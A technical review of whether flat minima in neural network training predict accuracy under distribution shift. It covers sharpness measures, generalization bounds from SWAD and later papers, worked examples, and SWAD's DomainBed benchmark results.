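# Whether flat minima predict performance under distribution shift

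## Flatness, sharpness and distribution shift: definitions and the claims to be tested

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on a set of training examples. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over those examples. The loss surface is a landscape in which each location is a possible setting of the weights and the height is the loss at that setting. Training moves downhill on this surface and ends in or near a minimum, a point from which no small step leads lower.

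A minimum is sharp if a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot, and flat if the same change raises it only a little. Since the 1990s some researchers have argued that networks in flat minima perform better on data they were not trained on. A stronger claim is that this also holds for data from a different distribution, such as drawings for a classifier trained on photographs. This would be useful if true, because people who deploy a model often have no labelled examples from the setting where it will be used, and measuring sharpness requires only the training data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists flatness among the model properties that researchers study when they have no test data.

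Test data are in-distribution when they come from the same joint distribution of inputs and labels as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. Yu and colleagues point out that no model can generalize to a test distribution that has nothing in common with the training distribution.

### Measuring sharpness

Write w for the weights, L(w) for the training loss, and δ for a small change to the weights. Sharpness is the rise in training loss when δ stays within a radius ρ. Worst-case sharpness takes the most damaging δ, and average-case sharpness takes the mean over random ones:

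S_max(w) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

S_avg(w) = E[L(w + δ)] − L(w), with δ drawn from a Gaussian N(0, ρ²I)

In the average-case formula, ρ sets the typical size of the noise on each weight, not a hard limit. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, measure both average-case and worst-case sharpness on small batches of training points and average over the batches. For the average case, they try 100 random perturbations per batch. The worst case requires a search, for which they use 20 steps of gradient ascent on the loss, so any published worst-case figure is an estimate of the maximum.

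For a small radius both quantities come down to curvature. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along perpendicular directions in weight space, and its trace is their sum. Expanding the loss around w gives

L(w + δ) − L(w) ≈ ∇L(w)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Random perturbations point uphill as often as downhill, so the gradient term averages to zero and S_avg ≈ (ρ²/2)·tr(H). At a minimum, the gradient is zero and the worst perturbation lies along the most curved direction, so S_max ≈ (ρ²/2)·λ_max(H), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Away from a minimum, the gradient term dominates and S_max ≈ ρ‖∇L(w)‖. The second case is common because practitioners often stop training large networks well before the training error reaches zero.

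The two measures can rank the same two networks in opposite order. If one network has curvatures 10, 0, 0, 0 along its four directions and another has 4, 4, 4, 4, the first is sharper by worst-case sharpness (a largest curvature of 10 against 4), but the second is sharper by average-case sharpness (a sum of 16 against 10).

### Why the size of the weights gets in the way

Suppose a network has one input x, two weights u and v, and output u·v·x. It has one training example, x = 1 with correct answer 1, and its loss is ½(uv − 1)². The weights u = 1, v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 both fit the example perfectly, and the two networks give the same output for every input. Adding 0.1 to v raises the first network's output on the training example to 1.1 and its loss to 0.005, but raises the second network's output to 2 and its loss to 0.5. The largest Hessian eigenvalue at such a minimum is u² + v²,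 which is 2 for the first network and 100.01 for the second.

Real networks have the same freedom. At least with the common ReLU units, one can multiply one layer's weights by a positive constant and divide the next layer's by it without changing the function. Normalization layers allow more rescalings of this kind. Andriushchenko and colleagues trace the objection to a 2017 paper by Dinh and colleagues.

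Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids this problem by changing the set of allowed perturbations. The condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ becomes ‖δ/|w|‖ ≤ ρ, dividing weight by weight, so that each weight moves in proportion to its size. In the example, a 10% change to v yields an output of 1.1 and a loss of 0.005 in both networks. In general, if multiplying the weights by factors c leaves the function unchanged, then every perturbation δ of the rescaled network corresponds to a perturbation δ/c of the original, with the same relative size and the same loss. The maximum and mean loss over the allowed perturbations are therefore the same for both networks.

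Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the outputs. A classifier produces one raw score, or logit, per class, and the usual cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct class's logit rises further above the others. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by ten changes no predicted class, but it shrinks both loss and sharpness. Logit normalization divides the logits by their standard deviation across classes before computing the loss, so logits of (2, 0, −2) and (20, 0, −20) both become roughly (1.22, 0, −1.22). This normalization can reverse the sign of a measured correlation, so Andriushchenko and colleagues report results with and without it.

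### Why a flat minimum might survive a shift

The test loss is computed on different examples, so it forms a different surface over the same weights. Suppose this surface has the same shape as the training surface but is displaced sideways by a small distance d. Weights at the bottom of the training valley then sit slightly up the wall of the test valley. If the curvature is h, the extra loss is ½hd². For d = 0.1, this is 0.005 in a flat valley with h = 1 and 0.5 in a sharp one with h = 100. Andriushchenko and colleagues credit this picture to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) and Keskar and colleagues (2016).

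*Rethinking Graph Generalization through the Lens of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) proposes a new training method for networks that take graphs as input. The method is based on the idea that a model stable under small changes to its parameters tends to do better on unseen distributions.

The argument assumes that the displacement is small and that the test surface keeps the shape of the training surface. Both assumptions are reasonable for a fresh sample from the training distribution, but much less obviously so for a move from photographs to sketches. The test surface could then have a hill where the training surface has a valley, in which case curvature measured on the training data would reveal little. Comparing two minima also requires the displacement to be about the same for both.

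### Two kinds of shift

*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) separates the features that determine a label, such as an airplane's shape, from those that only accompany it, such as its colour. The accompanying features can change between training and test in two ways.

Diversity shift occurs when some features appear in only the training data or only the test data. The standard example is PACS, a set of images in four styles. A model trained on its photographs, paintings and cartoons is tested on sketches, whose pencil lines are absent from the training images. Correlation shift occurs when the features appear in both training and test data but go with different labels. In Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colours, colour predicts the label during training and the relation is reversed at test time.

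With p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution, Ye and colleagues define

D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over accompanying features z that occur on only one side

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over those that occur on both

D_div and D_cor both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose there are two equally common colours, and each goes with its label 10% of the time in training and 90% of the time in testing. For each colour, the sum over the two labels is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and the square root is ½, so D_cor is 0.8. D_div is 0 because no colour is new. On real data the features aren't known in advance, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training examples from test examples and apply the formulas to the features it learns. They estimated D_cor at 0.67 on this version of Colored MNIST.

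Correlation shift can push accuracy well below chance. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) trained a model with ERM on two versions of Colored MNIST and tested it on a third, in which the link between colour and label was reversed. Accuracy was 10.0% on this two-class task, where guessing gives 50%. Flatness alone seems unlikely to help here, because colour predicts the training labels better than the digit does.

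Covariate shift is an older statistical term for a change in the inputs that does not change the relation between inputs and labels. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on additive models, describes diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift.

Ye and colleagues ran ERM and 15 algorithms designed for OOD data on datasets with diversity shift and datasets with correlation shift, and none of the 15 consistently beat ERM on both. None of those algorithms sought flat minima, but for methods that do, a gain under diversity shift is probably also weak evidence of a gain under correlation shift.

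### The test beds

Much of the evidence on flat minima comes from domain generalization, in which a model is trained on several source domains and tested on an unseen one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, the standard collection of datasets and rules for such comparisons. The five datasets relevant here are listed below, with the accuracy of DomainBed's ERM baseline on the unseen domains.

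| Dataset | Domains | Images | Classes | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art, cartoons, photos, sketches | 9,991 | 7 | 85.7% |
| VLCS | four photo collections | 10,729 | 5 | 77.4% |
| OfficeHome | art, clipart, product, real | 15,588 | 65 | 67.5% |
| TerraIncognita | four camera-trap locations | 24,788 | 10 | 47.2% |
| DomainNet | clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photos, sketches | 586,575 | 345 | 41.2% |

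The protocol is leave-one-domain-out. For PACS, one trains on three styles and tests on the fourth, hiding each style in turn, and averages the four accuracies. Every run on these five datasets starts from a ResNet-50, a convolutional image network pretrained on the large photo collection ImageNet. For each algorithm and hidden domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters (learning rate, batch size and other choices made before training), and repeated the whole study three times.

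DomainBed offers three rules for choosing one of the 20 models. Training-domain validation picks the model with the best accuracy on held-back data from the training domains. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out each training domain in turn and picks the hyperparameters that do best on average. Despite its name, it is not the test protocol. The oracle rule picks the model by its accuracy on data from the test domain, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept as valid benchmarking.

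The model-selection rule can matter more than the algorithm. On TerraIncognita, ERM scored 47.2% with training-domain validation and 52.7% with the oracle. Averaged across all datasets, no competing algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any rule. Any gain a flatness method reports on DomainBed should be judged against these results.

A second group of test sets has no training data of its own and is used to test models already trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-R contains renditions of the objects, such as paintings, toys and origami. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that its makers kept because a standard network misclassified them. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects or compression to ordinary test images at several strengths, and CIFAR-10-C does the same to CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. Ye and colleagues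 find that variants of ImageNet can mix diversity and correlation shift, whereas the corrupted images keep the objects and classes fixed and degrade only the picture.

MNLI is a dataset for training language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model can often get the right answer by saying yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words. HANS is a test set that includes pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer". McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that the resulting models performed almost identically on MNLI, but their accuracy on one part of HANS ranged from 5% to 55%. A measure that predicted these differences would be valuable, since in-distribution accuracy did not.

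### Ranking models, and by what

Studies of many models usually summarize the relation between sharpness and performance with Kendall's tau, which counts how often two quantities put a pair of models in the same order. For M models with test errors t and sharpness values s,

τ = 2/(M(M − 1)) · Σ sign(t_i − t_j)·sign(s_i − s_j), over all pairs i < j

Suppose four models, A to D, have sharpness ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 and test errors of 10, 12, 11 and 15 percent. In five of the six pairs, the sharper model has the higher error. The exception is B and C, where C is sharper but has the lower error. So τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. This is weak evidence, because a random ordering of four models gives a τ at least that high one time in six. A positive τ between sharpness and error means that flatter minima tend to have lower error. If a paper uses accuracy instead of error, the sign flips.

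The choice of models to compare also matters. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare only models with the same architecture and training set, reasoning that anything else changes the loss surface itself. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) follow an earlier benchmark and compute τ within groups of models that differ in a single hyperparameter, then average over the groups. Sharpness can rank models well within such groups but poorly across the whole pool.

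Studies also differ in the performance measure they compare with sharpness. Some use test error, and others use the generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Suppose one model reaches 99% on its training data and 84% on the target data, and another reaches 90% and 80%. The second model has the smaller gap, 10 points against 15, but the first is more accurate on the target data, which is what a user cares about. Nakai and colleagues warn that picking the model with the smallest gap can mean picking one that is less accurate on both source and target. They also use another gap, clean test accuracy minus accuracy on the corrupted images, which does not involve training accuracy.

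Test error and generalization gap rank models nearly identically when all the models have almost no training error. Andriushchenko and colleagues also found only small differences in their ImageNet experiments. The difference becomes serious when training accuracy varies widely across models.

### Three claims

Papers on flat minima and distribution shift make three claims, sometimes in the same paragraph, and evidence for one does not support the others.

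The method claim is that training procedures which flatten the minimum improve OOD accuracy. The main examples are SWAD, which averages the weights from a long stretch of training, and SAM, which minimizes the worst loss in a neighbourhood of the weights. One tests the claim by comparing the procedure with ERM, using the same data and tuning effort for both.

The ranking claim is that measured sharpness orders trained models by their OOD accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues split it into a strong hypothesis, that sharpness and generalization are highly correlated, and a weak one, that the flattest models generalize well even if some sharp ones do too. Testing either hypothesis requires a large pool of models but no new training method.

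The causal claim is that flatness itself improves accuracy under distribution shift. It is the hardest claim to test because the usual ways of making a minimum flatter also change other things.

A method that produces flatter minima can raise accuracy for another reason. Averaging weights, for instance, may help in the same way as combining several models. Sharpness can also correlate with accuracy, positively or negatively, because both depend on the learning rate. Finally, flattening could improve every model over its ERM counterpart while sharpness still fails to rank a mixed pool of models, if differences in data augmentation or pretraining affect accuracy more.

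The two-weight network above is enough to refute one version of the causal claim without any experiment. Changing its weights from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) multiplies the largest curvature by fifty but changes no prediction on any input, shifted or not. Sharpness without the adaptive correction therefore cannot by itself determine accuracy, and any defense of the causal claim has to specify which measure of flatness it uses.

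## Theoretical bounds that link flatness to error on a new domain

A generalization bound is an upper limit on a model's expected error on unseen data. The limit is the training error plus terms for whatever could make new data harder, and it holds with high probability over the random draw of the training set. Several bounds for models tested on a new domain include sharpness as one of these terms. If such a bound were close to the true error, low sharpness would guarantee good performance under distribution shift.

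### The SWAD theorems

The bound that later papers extend or dispute comes from Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021), in *SWAD*, which also introduced the weight-averaging method of that name. They consider I source domains D_1 to D_I with m training examples in total, and a target domain T. They assume that the loss on any example lies between 0 and 1, and that a single function assigns the labels in every domain, source and target alike. With ρ for the radius and η for the permitted probability of failure, their Theorem 1 states that with probability at least 1 − η, for any weights w,

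L_T(w) < max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) + (1/2I) Σ_i Div(D_i, T) + max_k √[(v_k ln(m/v_k) + ln(N/η)) / m]

Here L_T(w) is the expected loss on the target domain. The first term on the right, the robust empirical loss, is the highest training loss within the radius. It equals the training loss L(w) plus the worst-case sharpness S_max(w), so a flatter minimum lowers it.

The second term measures the shift. Div(D_i, T) is twice the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two domains. If 99% of sketches but only 1% of photographs have a plain white background, ½Div is at least 0.98. Its maximum is 1, reached when the two domains have no inputs in common.

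The third term, the confidence term, is the price of working from a finite sample. The proof covers the space of possible weights with N small balls. The VC dimension v_k of ball k is the largest number of examples that the networks in it can label in every possible way. For d weights and a weight space of width diam,

N = ⌈(diam/ρ)^d⌉

The proof has three steps:

1. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected losses under two distributions differ by at most ½Div. This replaces the target loss with the source loss plus the shift term.
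2. Each ball has a point where the expected source loss is highest. With high probability, the expected loss at all N of these points exceeds the training loss there by no more than the confidence term.
3. Any w lies in some ball, and the ball's worst point is within ρ of w. The training loss at that point is therefore no higher than the robust empirical loss of w.

Theorem 2 concerns one particular setting of the weights, the ŵ that minimizes the robust empirical loss:

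L_T(ŵ) − min L_T ≤ [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(ŵ + δ) − min L] + (1/I) Σ_i Div(D_i, T) + two confidence terms

The left side is how much ŵ's target loss exceeds the lowest possible target loss. The bracket on the right is small if some region of weights at least ρ wide has low training loss throughout. The divergence counts in full here because the proof passes from target to source twice. The shift term can therefore be as large as 2, and it reaches 1, the largest possible excess, when the average Div is 1.

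Cha and colleagues conclude that seeking flat minima leads to a smaller gap on the target domain. This goes beyond the theorem, because no one has shown that a practical training method finds ŵ. They describe their method, SWAD, as a heuristic with no guarantee of finding flat minima.

The result also assumes a bounded loss, but the cross-entropy loss that practitioners minimize has no upper limit. It assumes a single labelling function too, which excludes correlation shift in the sense of a change in the label for the same input. Earlier theory by Ben-David and colleagues includes a term for differing labelling functions. Cha and colleagues omit it for simplicity and note that it could be added without changing the rest of the proof, but flatness would not reduce it.

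### Putting numbers into the bound

PACS has about 10,000 images and a ResNet-50 has about 23 million weights. If the weight space is ten times as wide as the radius, ln N is 23,000,000 × ln 10, or about 53 million. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives about 73, before any contribution from the VC dimension or η. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the inequality is vacuous, meaning it holds for every network, including an untrained one. The version that Cha and colleagues prove in their appendix has 2m in place of m, which lowers the figure to about 51.

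The covering part of the bound shrinks slowly with more data. It is still about 9.5 with all 586,575 images of DomainNet, and reducing it to 1 would take about 53 million images.

Changing the radius ρ does not solve this problem. With 10,000 images, the covering part falls to 1 only if ρ exceeds 99.9% of the width of the weight space. The neighbourhood of any w would then contain nearly every network in that space, and the robust empirical loss would be roughly the loss of the worst one. A smaller radius increases the covering part, which is about 103 when ρ is a hundredth of the width and grows without limit as ρ goes to zero.

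Cha and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence term diverges as the radius shrinks to zero, although one would expect it to approach the term for ordinary training. They attribute this to the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all N balls, and note that the original analysis of SAM by Foret and colleagues behaves the same way. This is awkward for a theory of flatness, because sharpness reduces to curvature only at small radii, where the confidence term is largest.

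### Flatness and shift as separate terms

*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2022) raises a second objection, which a tighter confidence term would not remove. The bound adds the shift term to the robust loss, and flattening the minimum does not change the divergence between domains. If a flatter solution lowers the robust loss by 0.05, the bound on target loss falls by 0.05 whether the target is a new batch of photographs or a set of sketches.

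Cha and colleagues had conjectured that flat minima have a larger advantage over sharp ones under domain shift than on data from the training distribution. Theorem 1 does not support this, because the first step of its proof accounts for the shift in a way that holds for any weights. The proof uses flatness only afterwards, to bound the error on the source domains.

For a fixed architecture, dataset and radius, the bound can rank models only by their robust training loss, because the divergence and confidence terms do not depend on w. The ranking is therefore the same for every target domain and for the source domains.

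The bound also has the rescaling problem. With a radius of 0.1, it differs by about 0.49 between the two-weight network at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1), although the target losses are equal.

Ramé and colleagues use their objection to motivate a different account of weight averaging, based on its similarity to combining the predictions of several models. The objection does not show that Theorem 1 is false or that flat minima fail under shift. Flatness could help through a mechanism that this proof misses, and researchers have looked for one in later bounds.

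### A bound through robustness to changes in the input

Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, criticize the SWAD analysis for lacking a detailed treatment of the Hessian and try to connect sharpness to the shift itself, using a property called algorithmic robustness. A model is (K, ε)-robust if the space of labelled examples can be divided into K cells so that the loss on any training example differs by at most ε from the loss on any other example in its cell. A shift that only moves examples within their cells then has little effect on the loss.

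With n training examples, a sample T̂ of n examples from the target domain and a loss of at most M, their Theorem 3.1 states that with probability at least 1 − η

L_T(w) ≤ L(w) + M·d(S, T̂) + 2ε + 3M √[(2K ln 2 + 2 ln(2/η)) / n]

The distance d(S, T̂) is the sum over all cells of the absolute difference between the fraction of training examples and the fraction of target examples in the cell. If there are two cells, and the first contains 60% of the training examples and 40% of the target examples, d is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. It is 0 if the fractions match in every cell and 2 if no cell contains both kinds of example.

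This comes closer to an interaction between model and shift, because a model whose loss changes slowly as the input changes can have larger cells for the same ε, and larger cells absorb more of the shift. No term depends on the number of weights, whereas the error term in the older bound that Zou and colleagues take as their baseline grows with the size of the model.

To bring in sharpness, they bound ε for a special kind of network. It has one hidden layer of ReLU units whose incoming weights are random and stay fixed, so that training adjusts only the output weights w. They measure sharpness as

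κ(w) = ‖w‖² · tr(H)

Multiplying by the squared length of w cancels the effect of rescaling between layers. In the two-weight network with output weight v, κ = v²·u², which is 1 for both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Theorem 3.4 bounds ε above by an expression that increases with κ. The theorem assumes that the loss is convex in the network's output, that its second derivatives with respect to the input change at a limited rate within each cell, and that the highest-loss training example in each cell lies close to a point of minimum loss.

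The result holds only with some probability over the random hidden weights. Zou and colleagues give a formula for this probability. For inputs whose squared length equals their dimension, the formula tends to 1 − √(2/π), or about 0.2, as the dimension grows. A corollary covers these inputs by averaging over the data and the hidden weights instead, under further conditions. Zou and colleagues also prove related statements for ridge regression and a simplified two-layer network.

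The bound in Theorem 3.1 can be computed, but it is too loose to be useful. Zou and colleagues use 500 training points and set K to 1,000 in a synthetic experiment where a feature's link to the label changes between training and test. With M = 1 and η = 0.05, the last term of the formula is about 5, and bringing it below 1 would take roughly 12,500 examples. Their bound does increase with the shift in this experiment and is tighter than the baseline. K also tends to be large for realistic data. For example, a grid that only separates dark from light in each pixel of a 28 × 28 digit has 2^784 cells. Zou and colleagues avoid such a grid by computing K in a randomly projected space.

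Another difficulty is that the definition, read literally, requires labelled target examples, because the cells contain inputs together with their labels. Anyone with 500 such examples could test the model on them directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured error would be within about 6 percentage points of the true error with 95% confidence.

Zou and colleagues also test the link between κ and performance under shift. In the first experiment, they fit 50 points with ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty β on the squared length of the weights. They then create the shift by rotating the true weights by a growing angle. Larger β gave lower κ and a smaller rise in test loss.

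The length of the weights can account for this result. The Hessian in the formula for κ is XᵀX/n + βI, and its trace rises with β, so the whole fall in κ comes from the factor ‖w‖². A shorter weight vector also has an advantage under this particular shift. If the true weights have length 1, then after a half-turn a model that has learned them exactly has an expected squared error of 4, while one that always predicts 0 has an error of 1.

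The second experiment uses Rotated MNIST, a DomainBed dataset of handwritten digits at six angles from 0° to 75°. Zou and colleagues trained a small four-layer network with ERM, SWAD and two other methods, using six random seeds for each, and held out one angle at a time. Flatter models were more accurate on the held-out angle. This is direct evidence for the ranking claim, but the shift is mild because the angles in the main plot run from 15° to 60°, so each lies between angles used in training. Zou and colleagues also adjusted the scale of κ for each method before pooling the results, and how models from different methods rank depends on that adjustment.

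### A bound for sharpness-aware minimization

*Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) measures the shift by the Wasserstein distance W, the least total movement of probability mass needed to turn one distribution into another. Unlike Div, W is small when every input moves only a little. The paper assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is Lipschitz in the label, the input and the weights, so a change in any of these changes the loss by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

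Their bound relates weights w_μ on a domain μ to weights w_ν on another domain ν, with k weights and n examples:

L_μ(w_μ) ≤ L_ν(w_ν) + S_max(w_μ) + O(‖w_μ − w_ν‖ + W(μ, ν)) + O((1 + √[k ln(‖w_μ‖²/ρ²) + ln(n/η)]) / √n)

When a model is trained on ν and tested unchanged on μ, the two sets of weights are the same, so the distance between them is zero. The remaining sharpness term is the sharpness on μ, the new domain, and measuring it requires labelled data from that domain. People use flatness measures to avoid needing such data. The theorem also assumes that random noise in the weights raises the expected loss on μ, as it would at a local minimum, but training on ν does not guarantee this.

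Schapiro and Zhao do not state the constants hidden by the O(·) notation, so the bound cannot be calculated numerically. If the constant on the last term were 1, that term would be about 103 for a network with 23 million weights, 10,000 examples and a weight vector ten times as long as the radius.

Sharpness matters even less in this bound than in Theorem 1 of *SWAD*. The proof first shows that the expected losses on the two domains differ by at most a constant times ‖w_μ − w_ν‖ + W(μ, ν). This inequality already bounds L_μ(w_μ), whether the model is flat or sharp. The final theorem adds sharpness and sample-size terms that are never negative, so removing them would give a tighter bound that still holds.

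Schapiro and Zhao acknowledge the gap between their theory and their experiments, in which SAM beat their baseline optimizer. They extend the bound to gradual domain adaptation, in which a model adapts through a series of unlabelled intermediate domains, but the extended bound has the same asymptotic rate as an earlier one that does not involve sharpness. They suggest that analysing only the solutions SAM finds, instead of every possible model, might do better.

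### A two-feature example

The following example, constructed for illustration rather than taken from any of the papers, shows what even much tighter bounds could not establish.

A linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and trains with squared error on the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each labeled with its first coordinate. The second coordinate is always zero, so the training loss is (w₁ − 1)² and does not depend on w₂. Every setting with w₁ = 1 is a minimum with zero loss. At all these minima, the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0, worst-case and average-case sharpness are both ρ², and adaptive sharpness is also the same for every w₂.

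Now let the target inputs be (±1, ±1), with all four combinations equally likely and the label still equal to the first coordinate. The squared error on the target is w₂², so models with the same flatness and training error can have target errors from zero to arbitrarily large.

The training loss is a trough that is level along w₂, while the target loss, (w₁ − 1)² + w₂², is a round bowl. The argument that a flat valley tolerates a small displacement fails here because the target loss changes along w₂, where the training loss is flat. The training gradient with respect to w₂ is zero everywhere, so without a penalty on the weights, ERM, SAM and averaging along one run would all leave w₂ at its starting value.

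Zou and colleagues' κ does vary, because it includes the factor ‖w‖². Computed on the average training loss, κ is 2(1 + w₂²), which ranks these models correctly. But whether the ranking is correct depends on the labelling rule. If the true label is x₁ + x₂, the training data are unchanged, since x₂ is always zero there, but the target error becomes (w₂ − 1)².

| w₂ | Worst-case sharpness | κ | Target error if label is x₁ | Target error if label is x₁ + x₂ |
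|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ρ² | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | ρ² | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | ρ² | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Under either rule, one function labels both domains, as Cha and colleagues assume. The training set and the models are also the same under both, so any measure computed from them ranks the models the same way, even though the correct ranking reverses. No such measure, whether of curvature, weight length or anything else, can therefore rank these models correctly under both rules. To justify a ranking, a theory would need an assumption about how the target relates to the source, such as a preference for rules that ignore features absent from training.

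The SWAD theorem is consistent with the example only because its bound is so loose. With the squared error clipped at 1 to meet the theorem's assumption of a bounded loss, no model's error can exceed 1. Source and target inputs never coincide, so ½Div is 1 and the bound exceeds 1 for every model.

Upper bounds on error show that one model is better than another only when the first model's bound is below the second model's actual error. A model with a smaller upper bound can still have a higher error. For example, if the bounds for models A and B are 0.30 and 0.50, their true errors could be 0.25 and 0.10. None of these bounds is below 1 for a ResNet-50 on PACS, and competing algorithms in DomainBed often differ by only a point or two of accuracy, so experiments are needed to determine whether flatter networks do better on shifted data.

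## Dense weight averaging (SWAD) and its benchmark results

Alongside their theorems, Cha and colleagues proposed a practical method, stochastic weight averaging densely (SWAD), and compared it with ERM on the five DomainBed datasets. SWAD does not change the loss function, the architecture or the way the model is trained. The final model is an average of weights from different points in training.

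### Stochastic weight averaging

SWAD is a variant of stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which Izmailov and colleagues introduced in 2018. SWA starts from a network that has trained for a fixed number of epochs, or passes through the training data. It then continues training with a learning rate that stays high or rises and falls in cycles, which keeps the weights moving. SWA saves a copy of the weights every few epochs and averages the copies into one network, which takes no more compute to run than any single copy.

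Izmailov and colleagues argued that ERM tends to stop near the edge of a wide flat region, and that averaging moves the weights towards its centre. Suppose a network has one weight, and its loss is zero between −1 and 1 and climbs steeply outside that range. ERM might stop at 0.9, where increasing the weight by 0.2 raises the loss. If the run passed through 0.9, −0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.1, and a change of 0.2 in either direction doesn't affect the loss. The weights being averaged have to lie in the same flat region, because their average could have a high loss if a ridge separated them.

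Cha and colleagues considered SWA poorly suited to DomainBed because it usually averages fewer than ten copies of the model, too few to locate the centre of a flat region in a space of 23 million weights. The problem is worst on DomainNet, where DomainBed's 5,000 iterations amount to fewer than two epochs, so a method that saves one copy every few epochs has almost nothing to average.

The small datasets have the opposite problem, because training on them goes on too long. On PACS, ERM reached its best validation accuracy within six epochs of 83 iterations each. After that, the network overfits and its loss on held-back images rises. Cha and colleagues ran SWA by averaging ten copies of the network from the last fifth of training, which begins around epoch 48 on PACS, so all ten come from the overfitted part of the run.

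### SWAD step by step

SWAD saves weights at every iteration and uses the validation loss to decide which ones to average. The validation images are 20% of the images from the training domains, so the unseen domain has no part in the choice. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train with ERM at a constant learning rate, and measure the validation loss at regular checks. Cha and colleagues checked every 50 iterations on VLCS, every 500 on DomainNet and every 100 on the other datasets.
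2. Set the start point t_s at the first check whose loss is the lowest of the N_s checks beginning there.
3. Set the end point t_e at the first check that begins a run of N_e checks with losses all above r times the loss at t_s. If no such run occurs, the window lasts until training ends.
4. Average the weights from every iteration between t_s and t_e.

With E_val for the validation loss, the two conditions are

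min over i = 0, …, N_s − 1 of E_val(t_s + i) = E_val(t_s)

min over i = 0, …, N_e − 1 of E_val(t_e + i) > r · E_val(t_s)

The patience parameters N_s and N_e prevent a single noisy measurement from opening or closing the window. Cha and colleagues set them to 3 and 6 after a search on PACS and reused those values everywhere. They describe these parameters as numbers of iterations but measure the loss only at the checks, so in practice the parameters count checks. The tolerance r is 1.2 for VLCS and 1.3 for the other datasets.

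For example, suppose the validation losses at successive checks are 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.22, 0.21, 0.23, 0.25, 0.27, 0.28, 0.27, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31. The window opens at the third check, the first with a loss lower than the next two. With r = 1.3 the threshold is 0.26, and the window closes at the eighth check, which begins a run of six losses above 0.26. If the checks are 100 iterations apart, SWAD averages about 500 sets of weights, from iteration 300 to iteration 800.

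Because the procedure returns a single averaged network, the user doesn't have to pick a checkpoint afterwards. Cha and colleagues estimate that the additional validation checks lengthen training by 7% to 27%, depending on the dataset.

### Scores on DomainBed

Cha and colleagues followed the leave-one-domain-out protocol with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and repeated each experiment three times with different training and validation splits. They searched fewer hyperparameter settings than DomainBed does, which reduced the training runs per algorithm from about 4,142 to 396. They also tripled training on DomainNet to 15,000 iterations because they found that 5,000 were too few for the model to converge.

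The table gives percent accuracy on the unseen domains. "ERM, published" is the DomainBed baseline as quoted by Cha and colleagues, and "ERM, rerun" is their own run of it with the smaller search and the longer DomainNet schedule. The SWA column is the version with a constant learning rate.

| Dataset | ERM, published | ERM, rerun | SWA | SWAD | CORAL + SWAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.2 | 86.9 | 88.1 | 88.3 |
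| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.3 | 76.6 | 79.1 | 78.9 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 70.6 | 71.3 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 44.0 | 45.9 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.2 | 65.6 | 66.9 | 67.3 |

SWAD's reported gain over ERM is 3.6 points, from 63.3% to 66.9% averaged over five datasets. Part of this comes from training longer on DomainNet, which raised ERM from 40.9% to 44.0% without weight averaging. That accounts for 0.6 points of the average, about a sixth of the reported gain. Against the rerun ERM baseline, SWAD gains 2.7 points. The rerun did worse than the published baseline on PACS and VLCS, so taking the higher ERM score on each dataset gives a stricter baseline. It averages 64.5%, and SWAD beats it by 2.4 points.

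A gain of 2.4 points is still large for this benchmark, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found no algorithm that beat ERM by more than one point. SWAD beat both versions of ERM on all five datasets, and its standard error on each was between 0.1 and 0.3 points.

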